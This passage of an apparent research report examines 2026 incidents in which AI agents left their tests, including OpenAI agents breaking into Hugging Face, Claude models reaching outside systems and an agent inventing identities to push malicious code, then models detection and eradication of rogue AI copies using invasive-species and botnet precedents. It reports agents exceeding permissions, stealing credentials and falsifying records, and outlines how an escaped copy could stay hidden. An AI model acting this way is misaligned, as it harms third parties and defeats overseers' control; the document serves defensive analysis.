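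OpenAI had at least three chances to recognise the problem beforehand. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had brought down a shared service, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

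Agents were on the internet again on 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Over the next two days they copied four private code repositories and ran their own commands on 41 of the worker programs that serve Hugging Face's datasets. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Three days later it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which gives the company's own AI tools much of the credit for detecting the intrusion.

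On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, agents set off another alert inside OpenAI by doing something unrelated to the attack. OpenAI investigated and found stolen Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI hostname in its own investigation, so the two companies would probably have made the connection eventually. Hugging Face noticed the break-in within about two days, but OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents were responsible. By then, eight weeks had passed since agents first used the shared service to reach the internet.

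The attack had mostly died down before anyone intervened. METR found that many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR thinks an external process probably ended their runs, but doesn't know why. An event that stops many copies at once can end a population of any size, and this one seems to have happened by luck.

OpenAI's report describes commands, credentials and data crossing the network, but no weights. The agents left a control program on Hugging Face's machines, but it could only fetch and carry out commands, so it was useless without the agents, which were still running on OpenAI's hardware.

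### Other incidents and who found them

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began looking on 23 July and had identified all three by the next day, so the incidents had gone undetected because nobody had looked for them. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything.

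In one of the three incidents, the model stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real. In another, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, whose security systems removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real machines had run it. Nobody traced the package to Claude until the July review. Infosecurity Magazine reported in September that Anthropic's first search had missed a fourth incident, and that a wider search of 481 million transcripts had found no more.

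The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed its own incident much sooner. AISI says agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Scientific American reports that general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. According to the institute's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the activity took place from 25 to 28 July. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that no agent escaped, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access.

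OpenAI disclosed other cases over the summer. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) mentions an unreleased model that left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub before OpenAI paused it. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) covers two more cases that OpenAI made public in early August.

By September, outsiders were finding traces that the companies had not reported. Reuters described thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, trading test answers on an abandoned German wiki. Volunteers then kept finding similar sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The research organisation Transluce searched public web archives and found that agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June,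 apparently to answer a question about school counsellors from a public benchmark (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, 2026). The researchers told the department on 25 September, a hundred days later. The department had seen no effect on its services. The researchers also found that agents had tried and failed to attack Canada's national archive in May and June, but they weren't confident that these agents belonged to OpenAI.

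| Incident | What reached the outside | Delay | Who noticed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Commands and stolen data | About 2 days for the victim, 9 for OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Most agents had stopped before Hugging Face cut access |
| Anthropic's first three cases, from April | Break-ins and a malicious package | Up to about three months | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | One model stopped itself; a software library removed the package |
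| UK AI Security Institute, July | Messages and malicious code | A few days at most | Network monitoring and a software maintainer | The maintainer refused the code |
| US Department of Education, June | Web requests, including a failed attack | 100 days | Transluce | The attack failed |

Reports have continued since then. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October in which agents probed its site and impersonated staff during another company's safety test. The agents did not reach private data. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes two October posts by volunteers about agents whose model and operator nobody has identified.

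### Whether anything survived

No known incident left a self-sustaining population, but the investigations might have missed one. OpenAI's report describes a thorough clean-up of its own systems and one outside storage account, but no search for copies running elsewhere. METR's investigators mostly examined the week from 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach. Anthropic searched transcripts of its models' work and says that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in the first three incidents. Transluce and the volunteers can find agents that use public archives, but would miss a copy that never used one.

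Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* comes closer to a search for AI systems at large. It is a deliberately vulnerable decoy server that uses techniques to recognise AI agents among its attackers, and it has logged more than 16 million interactions. But it could detect a rogue copy only if the copy attacked that kind of server.

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 gives some reason to doubt that a population survived. It concluded that AI agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but could not make them robust against active efforts to shut them down. However, the assessment covered February and March, before the July attack. Its conclusion is also less reassuring about a deployment nobody has noticed, since nobody will be trying to shut it down.

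### What makes a copy conspicuous

The agents of 2026 were easy to notice. An opinion article in ThePrint compares the attack on Hugging Face, with its more than 17,000 recorded actions, to a burglar kicking in the front door. Most of the agents were trying to pass a test and had no reason to care whether people noticed them later. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents in its sample showed an interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent did so in small trials. But in the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool an automated marker, not a human investigator.

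A copy trying to last could avoid much of this conspicuous activity. Transferring a large model's weights is hard to hide, but once the copy is running elsewhere, it may send and receive little more than text. Eight B300 chips working at full capacity look much the same whether a start-up or a rogue AI is renting them. Hijacked hardware is riskier, because the owner may notice a slow machine or an unexpected bill. A failed payment or a false identity can also draw attention, but a human sympathiser with a valid bank card avoids both problems.

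An escaped copy's behaviour may reveal more than its hardware does. Victims of hacking and fraud complain, but a copy that does ordinary paid work may have satisfied customers. A dormant copy uses no chips and sends no messages, so the only way to find it is to search the disk it is on.

To multiply, a copy has to acquire more machines, and that usually means spending more money or breaking into something, which can expose it. The copies that are hardest to find are therefore likely to have a low R, and some may be so cautious that they stop running before they have made another copy.

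Developers would also lose their best source of evidence. Anthropic found its incidents by reading transcripts, and OpenAI reconstructed the attack from the agents' logs and written reasoning. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since added, which reads models' reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. None of these methods works on a copy running on somebody else's server. A real escape could therefore take longer to notice than the 2026 incidents did, at least if the copy tried to hide.

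### Comparing delays

Ordinary computer intruders often go unnoticed for a week or more. The security company Mandiant reported a median of 11 days before detection for the break-ins it investigated in 2024. The median was 10 days when the victim found the intruder and 26 when an outsider reported it. Some criminals shorten the delay by demanding a ransom, which an AI copy trying to stay hidden would not do. The median also excludes undetected intruders.

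Introduced species can go unrecorded for years. The emerald ash borer, an Asian beetle, was discovered near Detroit in 2002, but tree rings later showed that it had been killing ash trees there by the late 1990s. Biologists also describe a lag phase, in which a population stays small for a long time before it grows quickly. The parasitic wasp in Japan seems to have had a lag phase of about 18 years.

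Some of this lag depends on how fast the population doubles. A population that doubles every year takes ten years to grow from one pair to about a thousand pairs, and people may not notice the first few hundred. AI copies could double ten times in ten weeks, or in ten days. During an 11-day delay, one copy would become about three if the population doubled every week, but about 2,000 if it doubled every day. A detection delay that would be excellent for a beetle could therefore be far too long for AI copies.

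Larger populations are also easier to notice. Suppose the number of copies grows at a steady rate g per day, and each copy has a chance h per day of giving itself away. If we ignore the luck of the first few copies, there is an even chance that somebody has noticed one by day:

t = ln(1 + 0.69 × g/h)/g

For a population that doubles every week, g is about 0.099. If h is 1 per cent, there is an even chance of discovery by day 21, when there are about eight copies. If h is 0.1 per cent, there is an even chance by day 43, when there are about 70. Making each copy ten times harder to notice therefore only doubles the delay, but defenders then face almost nine times as many copies. A lone copy that never multiplied would have an even chance of going unnoticed for 69 days if h is 1 per cent, and for nearly two years if h is 0.1 per cent.

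### Finding one copy and finding them all

Even when somebody notices a copy, they may not know how many others there are. OpenAI had this problem on its own hardware. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on the family of models behind the attack was shut down. Six days later, they found another version from the same family still in use. Copies will be harder to find on computers the company doesn't own or know about.

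What agents leave behind can also undo a clean-up. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found credentials that earlier agents had left in a shared store and used them to regain administrator access. This did not require any earlier agent to survive. An escaped copy could similarly leave passwords, money or instructions for a later one, and these could remain after every running copy had been removed.

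Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals a search has missed. Suppose two teams search independently for rogue copies. The first finds 30, the second finds 20, and 12 copies are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40 per cent, so its 20 copies are probably about 40 per cent of the total. That suggests a population of 50, of which the teams have found 38 between them. But the method assumes that every copy is equally easy to find. Dormant copies would escape both teams, so the true number could be much higher.

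### What the record leaves out

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. No agent in these cases took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, but an agent that erased the evidence effectively would be unlikely to appear in the list.

The public record is also far from complete. Axios reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents (cited in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do.

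Under-detection would distort any success rate calculated from known escapes. Suppose that 100 copies escape and ten establish lasting populations. If people notice 60 per cent of the failures, often because catching the copy is what made it fail, but only 20 per cent of the successes, the record will contain 54 failures and two successes. The success rate will then appear to be under 4 per cent, although the true rate is 10 per cent. If there were only three lasting populations, each with the same 20 per cent chance of being noticed, there would be about an even chance that nobody knew of any.

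As far as anyone knows, no model weights escaped in the incidents of 2026, so the incidents don't count as failed attempts to found a population and can't provide even a biased estimate of how often such attempts succeed. They do show that agents can act outside their test environments for weeks before anyone responds effectively.

The absence of any known rogue population is evidence against fast growth. A copy that escaped in mid-April and doubled every week would have had about a million descendants by early September, and somebody would almost certainly have noticed their demand for hardware. With an R of 1.25 and a doubling time of fourteen weeks, the same copy would have about five descendants in early December, and they could easily still be running unnoticed.

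## How large an invasion can still be eradicated

People have eradicated well over a thousand established populations of introduced species, from patches of weeds to rats on whole islands. Records of these eradications give some idea of how large a population can grow before removing it becomes unrealistic.

The best-known figures come from Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn, who in 2002 examined 53 infestations of 18 weeds that California was trying to eradicate. The state had finished with 24 and was still working on 29. It usually succeeded where the weed covered less than a hectare, which is somewhat larger than a football pitch. It had eradicated about a third of the infestations between 1 and 100 hectares, a quarter of those between 100 and 1,000, and none of the larger ones. Rejmánek and Pitcairn thought success above 1,000 hectares very unlikely with the resources such programmes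 normally get.

*Eradication of Exotic Weeds in Australia* (Hester, Odom and colleagues, 2004) reports that larger infestations took more hours of work in total but received fewer hours per hectare. Some of the large failures may therefore reflect too little work per hectare. But unfinished projects had used more hours on average than finished ones, so effort alone doesn't explain the successes. Unfinished projects use more hours because stubborn infestations keep needing work after easy ones are gone.

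Hester and colleagues found the same patterns in 12 Australian programmes, with one exception to the 1,000-hectare limit. Western Australia eradicated kochia, a tumbleweed, from roughly 2,200 hectares with about seven hours of work per hectare, whereas clearing 50 hectares of bitterweed in Queensland had taken 59 hours per hectare. Kochia was unusually easy to find because it had arrived as seed for farmers to sow on salty land, and fences stopped the dead plants from blowing away with their seeds.

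### Insects, diseases and rats

Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012), in *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, compared 136 campaigns against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases, of which 49 per cent had succeeded. The extent of the infestation made a clear difference to success, while the speed of the response, the authorities' preparedness and whether the campaign took place on an island did not. Campaigns against a single small infestation did best, but 32 per cent of national campaigns, which usually faced more than ten separate infestations, also succeeded. For software, the number of separate infestations is a better measure of extent than area, because ten copies at ten hosting companies may be harder to remove than a hundred at one.

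Surprisingly, speed made no difference, but the analysis could easily have missed an effect. About three quarters of the campaigns began within a year, so there were few slow responses to compare them with. When the arrival date was unknown, Pluess and colleagues measured response time from the first record, so a campaign could count as quick even if the species had already spread unnoticed through a long lag phase. *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012), a second analysis, covered 173 campaigns and found better odds when work began within four years of detection, and also when it began before the infestation reached a critical extent.

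The highest success rates come from islands. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,550 eradication attempts on 998 islands up to 2019, almost all against mammals, and reports a success rate of 88 per cent. This rate excludes 167 cases in which the animals later came back and about 156 that were unfinished or had no clear result. Other reviews treat such cases differently, so the table below counts them all as unsuccessful.

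| Target | Attempts | Successes | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates on islands | 1,550 | 1,081 | 70% |
| Insects and other arthropods, worldwide | 672 | 395 | 59% |
| Invertebrates, plants and plant diseases | 136 | 66 | 49% |
| Weeds in California | 53 | 24 | 45% |
| Plants in the Galápagos | 30 | 4 | 13% |
| Weeds threatening nature in New Zealand | 111 | 4 | 4% |

This method is biased against weed programmes, because one that will eventually succeed may take decades. The differences are still too large for size alone to explain. The typical successful rat eradication covered only about 10 hectares, but trappers in eastern England removed every coypu, a large South American rodent, from 19,210 square kilometres. That is almost 2,000 times the area at which Rejmánek and Pitcairn thought weeds could no longer be eradicated.

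### One alga with two outcomes

The aquarium strain of the seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* spread widely in the Mediterranean, but California eradicated it from its own waters. The strain is a clone that spreads when pieces break off and grow into new plants, so a single fragment can found a population, as a single running copy of an AI might.

In 1984, divers found about one square metre of the seaweed Caulerpa taxifolia below the Oceanographic Museum in Monaco, which kept the same strain in its tanks. Nobody removed it, and by 1989 it covered about a hectare. Scientists and officials argued about where it had come from and how much harm it would do, while anchors and fishing nets carried fragments along the coast. By the end of 2000 it affected about 131 square kilometres of seabed off six countries. It has since declined in many places, but nobody has eradicated it from the Mediterranean.

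In June 2000, divers checking eelgrass in a lagoon north of San Diego found the same strain, and more soon turned up in ponds connected to Huntington Harbour, farther up the coast. The lagoon held about 0.13 hectares of the alga, scattered over 42 hectares, and the ponds covered 1.1 hectares. Seventeen days after the discovery, crews began covering the patches with tarpaulins and putting chlorine underneath. They found the last of the alga in 2002, but divers kept searching, and officials declared it eradicated in 2006. The effort cost about $7 million.

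California succeeded even though its lagoon contained more than a thousand times as much of the alga as divers first saw off Monaco. By 2000 everyone could see what had happened in the Mediterranean, so the agencies quickly agreed to attempt eradication and found the money. They also had the advantage of sheltered water, where they could restrict boating and fishing. At California's cost of about $160,000 per infested hectare, clearing the Mediterranean in 2000 would have cost around $2 billion, and the deep, open water would have made the work harder.

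South Australia eradicated the alga from a much larger area, an artificial seawater lake seven kilometres long, by making the water too fresh for it to survive. This meant nobody had to find every plant. No comparable method was possible on an open coast.

### What eradication requires

To eradicate a population, people have to be able to reach every individual, remove individuals faster than the survivors replace them, keep new ones from arriving, and find the last few.

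Reaching every individual depends partly on access and consent. The success rate for removing vertebrates was 82 per cent on islands where people live, compared with 88 per cent overall. Poison accounted for 95 per cent of successful rat eradications. Its advantage is that crews can spread it over a whole island, including where nobody has seen a rat.

How fast removal has to be depends on how fast the population grows. Suppose searchers remove a share f of the population on each sweep, and the survivors multiply by λ before the next one. Each round multiplies the population by λ(1 − f), so it shrinks only if:

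f > 1 − 1/λ

If the population doubles between sweeps, searchers must remove more than half of it each time. If it grows tenfold, they must remove more than 90 per cent. Starting from N individuals, the number of sweeps needed to bring the expected number of survivors below one is:

ln(N) / −ln[λ(1 − f)]

If a population doubles between sweeps and searchers remove 90 per cent of it each time, five sweeps are enough to eradicate a thousand individuals, and nine are enough for a million. If the searchers remove only 60 per cent, eradicating a thousand individuals takes 31 sweeps. A large population can therefore still be eradicated if its members are easy to find, although each sweep will cost more.

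Western Australia's campaign to eradicate skeleton weed, which began in 1974, often succeeded on individual farms but failed overall. It eliminated the weed from half of the treated farms that stayed in quarantine long enough to check, but people found new infestations at an increasing rate. After about thirty years, the state switched to containing the weed.

Eradicating insects and other arthropods seems to depend heavily on being able to find them. Of the 672 programmes against them, 505 had a known outcome, and 78 per cent of those succeeded. The odds of success were about eight times as high for species that are easy to detect, usually because a trap baited with a chemical lure attracts them. Success rates were 87 per cent for programmes against flies and 86 per cent for those against moths and butterflies, but only 59 per cent for those against beetles. Insects that live inside wood,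 such as the emerald ash borer, were especially difficult to eradicate.

Area had a milder effect. Each tenfold increase divided the odds of success by about 1.3, so a programme with an 80 per cent chance at one square kilometre would have about a 65 per cent chance at a thousand. This makes a universal size limit hard to defend, although the estimate averages over very different pests and comes from programmes that agencies thought worth attempting.

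A strong Allee effect would make the last stage easier, because people would only need to push the population below its critical size. Biologists have found evidence of such an effect at the edge of the gypsy moth's range in the United States. But Pluess and colleagues cite unpublished work suggesting that strong Allee effects are rare in many kinds of animal. Counting on one in AI copies would be risky before anyone has shown that they need other copies to survive or spread.

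New arrivals can undo a complete eradication. Of the 680 rat eradications that did not fail outright, reinvasion reversed 135, or about one in five. California has run programmes against the Mediterranean fruit fly since 1975, and experts have disagreed about whether the flies that keep turning up are new arrivals or descendants of survivors. The answer affects what to do next, because better border checks won't help if the flies descend from survivors.

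Finding no survivors is also weak evidence that there are none. On Phillip Island in Australia, researchers estimated that 11 foxes remained in June 2012. They calculated that after three years of searching at the same rate without finding a fox, the chance that the foxes were gone would be only 69 per cent.

### Seeds in the soil

Many plants leave a seed bank, living seeds in the soil that can restart the population after people have removed every visible plant. To eradicate the plants, people have to return each year and remove new seedlings before they produce seeds. A dormant copy could similarly restart a rogue AI population.

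Suppose a site has 10,000 seeds in the soil and half of them die or sprout each year. The expected number left would fall to about ten after ten years and below one after 14, and the chance that any remained would fall to 1 per cent after 20. Bedstraw, a weed of grain crops, can produce up to 1,000 seeds in a year, so overlooking one bedstraw plant in year ten could set the programme back by almost seven years.

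Even a small infestation can take a long time to eradicate. Late boneset covered 10 square metres beside a disused Queensland railway when people discovered it in 1962, and 230 square metres by the following May. In 1970, eight years into the effort, searchers found two more plants about a kilometre away. The infestation never occupied more than about half a hectare, but eradication took until 1980.

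Under a common rule, a weed counts as eradicated after three years without a plant. Three years is too short for bedstraw, whose seeds can survive for five, and for any species with longer-lived seeds. Panetta (2011), in *Estimating and influencing the duration of weed eradication programmes*, gives a method for estimating a programme's length from the infested area, the longest time the seeds survive, and yearly records of whether anyone found the weed at each site.

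How often and when people look for an invader also affects whether they eradicate it. EPPO's *Elimination of plants at the site scale* summarises research in which how often people monitored a site, how long the seeds survived and how long the plant was detectable influenced whether people eliminated it there. How easy the site was to reach mattered relatively little. Branched broomrape, a parasite of crops, grows mostly underground and appears for only a few weeks a year, so even a careful inspection in the wrong month would miss it.

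### The programmes nobody starts

Agencies tend to fight the invasions they think they can beat. Two Australian weed scientists advised that eradication is most feasible when a weed covers less than 100 hectares at no more than three accessible sites. If agencies follow such advice, the larger invasions they attempt will be unusually promising. Suppose there are a hundred large infestations, and agencies attempt the ten easiest and eradicate three. The recorded success rate will be 30 per cent, even if the other ninety were hopeless.

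Where the campaigns took place also matters. In the review of 136 campaigns, 62 per cent were in artificial habitats, including greenhouses that people could seal or empty. Spatz and colleagues warn that people underreport failures. Some selection instead lowers the recorded success rate, because governments occasionally call a programme an eradication for political reasons when they can realistically hope only to suppress the pest.

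New Zealand's weed programmes suggest that an invasion's known size can also be misleading. The four successes each covered less than a hectare in total, but many programmes of similar size did not succeed. Misjudging how far the weed extended was a major reason for abandoning programmes. An infestation can look small enough to eradicate because nobody has found the rest of it, and the same could be true of a rogue population with three known copies.

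## Removing a program that has spread across the internet

The closest precedent for removing a rogue AI population is removing malicious software, which also copies itself onto other people's computers. Security companies and police have often taken control of such programs from the criminals who ran them, but have had much less success removing the programs from infected computers.

### Conficker, Emotet and Mirai

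The Conficker worm began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. In January 2009, about 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch. For a year after the worm appeared, the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) puts the number of infected computers at between 5 and 13 million. One security company estimated a peak of 15 million, which others thought too high.

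Each computer infected with the Conficker worm tried to contact 250 web addresses a day for new instructions, and the worm's author needed to register only one of them to take control. An informal group of companies and researchers registered or blocked the addresses first. The author then released a version that picked from 50,000 addresses a day and could also pass updates directly between infected computers. To block the new addresses, the group had to win the cooperation of more than 100 countries in less than three weeks, and it largely succeeded. The author lost control of most of the infected computers, but the worm stayed on them.

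Conficker's numbers then fell slowly. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, tracked the worm in 62 countries and found a median decline of 37 per cent a year. Nearly a million machines still had it after six years. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but the worm declined no faster there than elsewhere. In 2011, police arrested several people who had used Conficker to sell fake antivirus software, but the decline had already begun.

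Cleaned machines didn't always stay clean, either. Some people saved their files to a USB stick, cleaned the computer and then reinfected it from the stick. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, made a "vaccination" tool after organisations reported that the worm had reinfected cleaned machines when they restarted.

Some old infections remain because removing them would be too disruptive. *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (Carhart and Hoff, 2026) reports that malicious programs have survived in industrial networks for years, and sometimes decades. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) reports that investigators often find between 10 and 70 different worms in one such network, on computers that are too old for modern security software and too important to switch off. Few of these computers could run a language model, but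 they could store one or host a small agent that sends queries to a model elsewhere.

Emotet, which spread mainly by email, infected more than 1.6 million computers. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized its servers and used them to send infected computers an update that deleted the program in April. This was much faster than the clean-up of Conficker, and it worked because whoever controlled the servers could control Emotet. By November, another criminal network was installing a new version.

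The Mirai malware controlled 200,000 to 300,000 routers, cameras and other small devices at its peak. One of its three creators published the code in 2016. All three pleaded guilty in a US court the following year, but by then other people were using the code to build their own versions. Similarly, if a rogue agent ran on an open-weight model, arresting the person who first released the agent would not take the model away from everyone else.

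### A network that nobody runs

The Mozi botnet is a better comparison for AI copies with no centre and no owner. It began infecting routers and similar devices in 2019, and each infected device stores the program and passes it directly to others. In late 2023, somebody sent an update that replaced Mozi with a harmless program. Nobody knows whether Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities sent it.

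Two years later, *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still found about 12,500 infected devices a day. Other researchers had counted around 17,000 a day in 2022, before the update. The methods differed, so the comparison is rough, but Mozi had clearly not died out. Nobody seemed to be maintaining it. The newest flaw it used dated from 2022, and no new versions or instructions appeared during ten months of observation.

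The Mozi botnet could even grow without an operator. In September 2025, the number of infected addresses at one internet provider in Pakistan jumped from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that old, vulnerable devices had joined the network. Mozi's population therefore depends partly on people who keep connecting insecure equipment.

Devices infected with Mozi keep lists of one another, and 83 long-lived devices, or 0.02 per cent of the network, appeared on the lists of 71 per cent of the others. Removing those 83 could make it much harder for the rest to communicate. Each remaining device could still find and infect new ones by itself, however, so the infection might continue in fragments. Losing the best-connected members would disrupt rogue AI copies that relied on cooperation more than copies that could each multiply alone.

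### Servers, operators and machines

Seizing a control server works only if the copies depend on it. An AI copy that runs its own weights needs no instructions. An agent that sends every question to a commercial model is more like Emotet, because the model's provider can stop all such agents at once. Even against ordinary criminals, defenders have to keep taking down control servers. Lumen, which operates part of the internet's backbone, reports 5,000 disruptions of control servers in 2025 and monitors about 46,000 of them a day.

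Arresting an operator removes someone who might pay for copies, improve them or start new ones. If a rogue population depended on one sympathiser's money, an arrest could end it within a month or two, when the server rent came due. There might be nobody to arrest if the copies earned enough to pay that rent themselves.

The remaining option is to clean the machines, which works on any copy but usually requires every owner's help. In June 2026, police acting against a criminal operation called SocGholish obtained login details for about 1.4 million hacked websites. Shadowserver passed on the data so that the people responsible for the sites could secure them, according to its *News & Insights*. Many owners do nothing about a problem that isn't hurting them. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers ignored Conficker because its author had lost control of it. Providers might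 also ignore a rogue AI that seemed harmless.

Large AI models should be easier to clean up than Conficker in one respect. Conficker used so little computing power that few owners noticed it, whereas a copy of Kimi K3 occupies eight chips that rent for about $87 an hour and that their owner will want to use. A small model on a neglected home device is more likely to go unnoticed, as Conficker did.

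### How fast removal has to be

If the number of AI copies doubles every three days, roughly in line with Anthropic's projection for small models, one copy becomes about 1,000 in 30 days. The population grows by 26 per cent a day, so defenders must remove more than 21 per cent of the copies every day to shrink it.

Let g be the population's growth rate, which is ln(2) divided by the doubling time, and let r be the rate at which defenders remove copies. If they begin after D days, the time they need to bring the expected number of copies down to one is:

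days to clear = (g × D)/(r − g)

With a doubling time of three days, the growth rate g is 0.23 a day. The table uses a removal rate of 0.5 a day throughout, which means that a copy lasts two days on average once the search begins. If the search begins after 30 days, clearing the population takes about 26 more days.

| Doubling time | Daily removal needed to stop growth | Copies after 10 days | Days to clear | Copies after 30 days | Days to clear |
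|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 1,000 | Never | 1 billion, if hardware allowed | Never |
| 2 days | 29% | 32 | 23 | 33,000 | 68 |
| 3 days | 21% | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 26 |
| 7 days | 9% | 3 | 2 | 20 | 7 |

Each day of delay adds a fixed amount to the time needed to clear the population, about six hours if it doubles every week and more than two days if it doubles every two days.

After those 26 days, the expected number of remaining copies is one, and there is about a 58 per cent chance that none remain. Defenders would need about 35 days to be 95 per cent sure that every copy had gone. They would also have to keep searching at full effort while finding almost nothing, and many campaigns against weeds and rats run into trouble at that stage.

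A removal rate of 0.5 a day is ambitious. Conficker's net decline of 37 per cent a year comes to about 0.13 per cent a day. Mozi's infections disappear much faster, after about 49 hours on average, which implies a removal rate close to the one in the table. But Mozi's population stayed roughly level because it infected devices about as quickly as it lost them.

The calculation also assumes that defenders can reach every copy equally easily. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 copies are with hosting companies that act on complaints, where defenders remove them at a rate of 0.5 a day. The other 100 are with companies that mostly ignore complaints, where the rate is 0.1. If new copies stay with the same kind of company as their parents, the total falls to about 390 in the first week, so the campaign appears to be working even though the copies at the uncooperative companies are still multiplying. After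 about 18 days the total is back to 1,000. Defenders would do better to track the number of copies at each company than the overall total.

### Copies that are not running

A person or another rogue copy could restart a dormant copy, as could a simple timer that loads the model if it hasn't received a signal for a month. A company could also restart one accidentally by restoring a server from a backup it made while the rogue copy was there.

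*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response to a rogue AI into two steps. Containment stops the AI from operating and spreading, for instance by cutting off its computers or networks. Threat neutralisation removes the danger before anyone lifts those restrictions. If defenders skip neutralisation, dormant copies could start operating and spreading again as soon as the networks are back.

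Better defences can make dormant copies fairly harmless even if nobody finds them. Suppose a clean-up misses 100 dormant copies. Each year, 5 per cent of those remaining are started and 20 per cent disappear when people wipe or throw away the disks, so about 20 of the 100 will eventually run again. If R is 1.1 under the defences in place at the time, there is about an 84 per cent chance that at least one of them founds a lasting population. If R is 0.9, none of them will, and each will produce a line of about ten copies on average before the line dies out.

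Deleting files is still worthwhile for a secret proprietary model. If defenders found all but ten of the dormant copies, the 84 per cent chance would fall to 17 per cent. Anyone who came across one of the ten would also need expensive hardware to run a model close to the frontier. But the effort would be wasted if somebody published the weights. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list one remedy, building models that run only on particular hardware, but rate the technology as far from ready.

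If the model is open-weight, deleting the rogue population's copies of the weights achieves little because anyone can download them again. A fresh download becomes a rogue agent only if somebody gives it instructions, tools and a place to run, so the files worth finding are the agent's own instructions, memories and passwords. If those are simple enough for anyone to rewrite, the supply of potential founders is practically unlimited, and defenders can only try to keep R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, below one.

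### Who can order a shutdown

No single authority can order every copy shut down. Developers and cloud companies control only their own hardware. Governments can go further, but mostly within their own borders. In April 2021, a US court allowed the FBI to delete back doors that hackers had left on hundreds of privately owned email servers, without asking the owners first. The same approach could work on AI copies whose locations the police knew. But the FBI's operation didn't fix the flaw that had let the hackers in, so a self-copying program could have returned.

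Cooperation can sometimes replace legal power. The Conficker group had no official sponsor and relied on voluntary help from the organisations that manage internet addresses. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that AI developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures and that governments improve their coordination, both of which are much easier to do before an escape.

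Gentler tools, such as security patches, mostly work by slowing growth. If patches closed enough holes to lengthen the doubling time from three days to six, clearing 1,000 copies at a removal rate of 0.5 a day would take 18 days instead of 26. But Conficker spread widely even though a patch already existed, and an AI worm that can switch to newly published flaws would be harder to stop this way. Patching also doesn't affect copies running on legitimately rented machines.

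Payment and identity checks are better suited to copies that rent their computers. A bank that freezes one account could stop every copy that pays its rent from that account, even if nobody knows where the copies are. Cloud companies could also ask for proof of identity before renting out powerful chips. These checks would miss copies that run on hacked machines or have help from a human sympathiser, and they would work poorly if even a few companies didn't apply them.

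Data centres are the easiest place for governments to add controls. Barnett and colleagues examined tools for halting dangerous AI development, many of which would also help to find rogue copies. They see no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or restricting what runs inside them. They consider controls on consumer computers and controls built into chips far from ready. Authorities could therefore be ready fairly soon to shut down large models, but they would have trouble shutting down one small enough to run on a gaming graphics card.

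### Emergency options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options the United States could try at short notice, and without other countries' help, if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened human survival. It finds serious problems with all three.

The most destructive method is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and data centres may be especially well shielded. The power grid is more vulnerable, but people depend on it at least as much as the AI does. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

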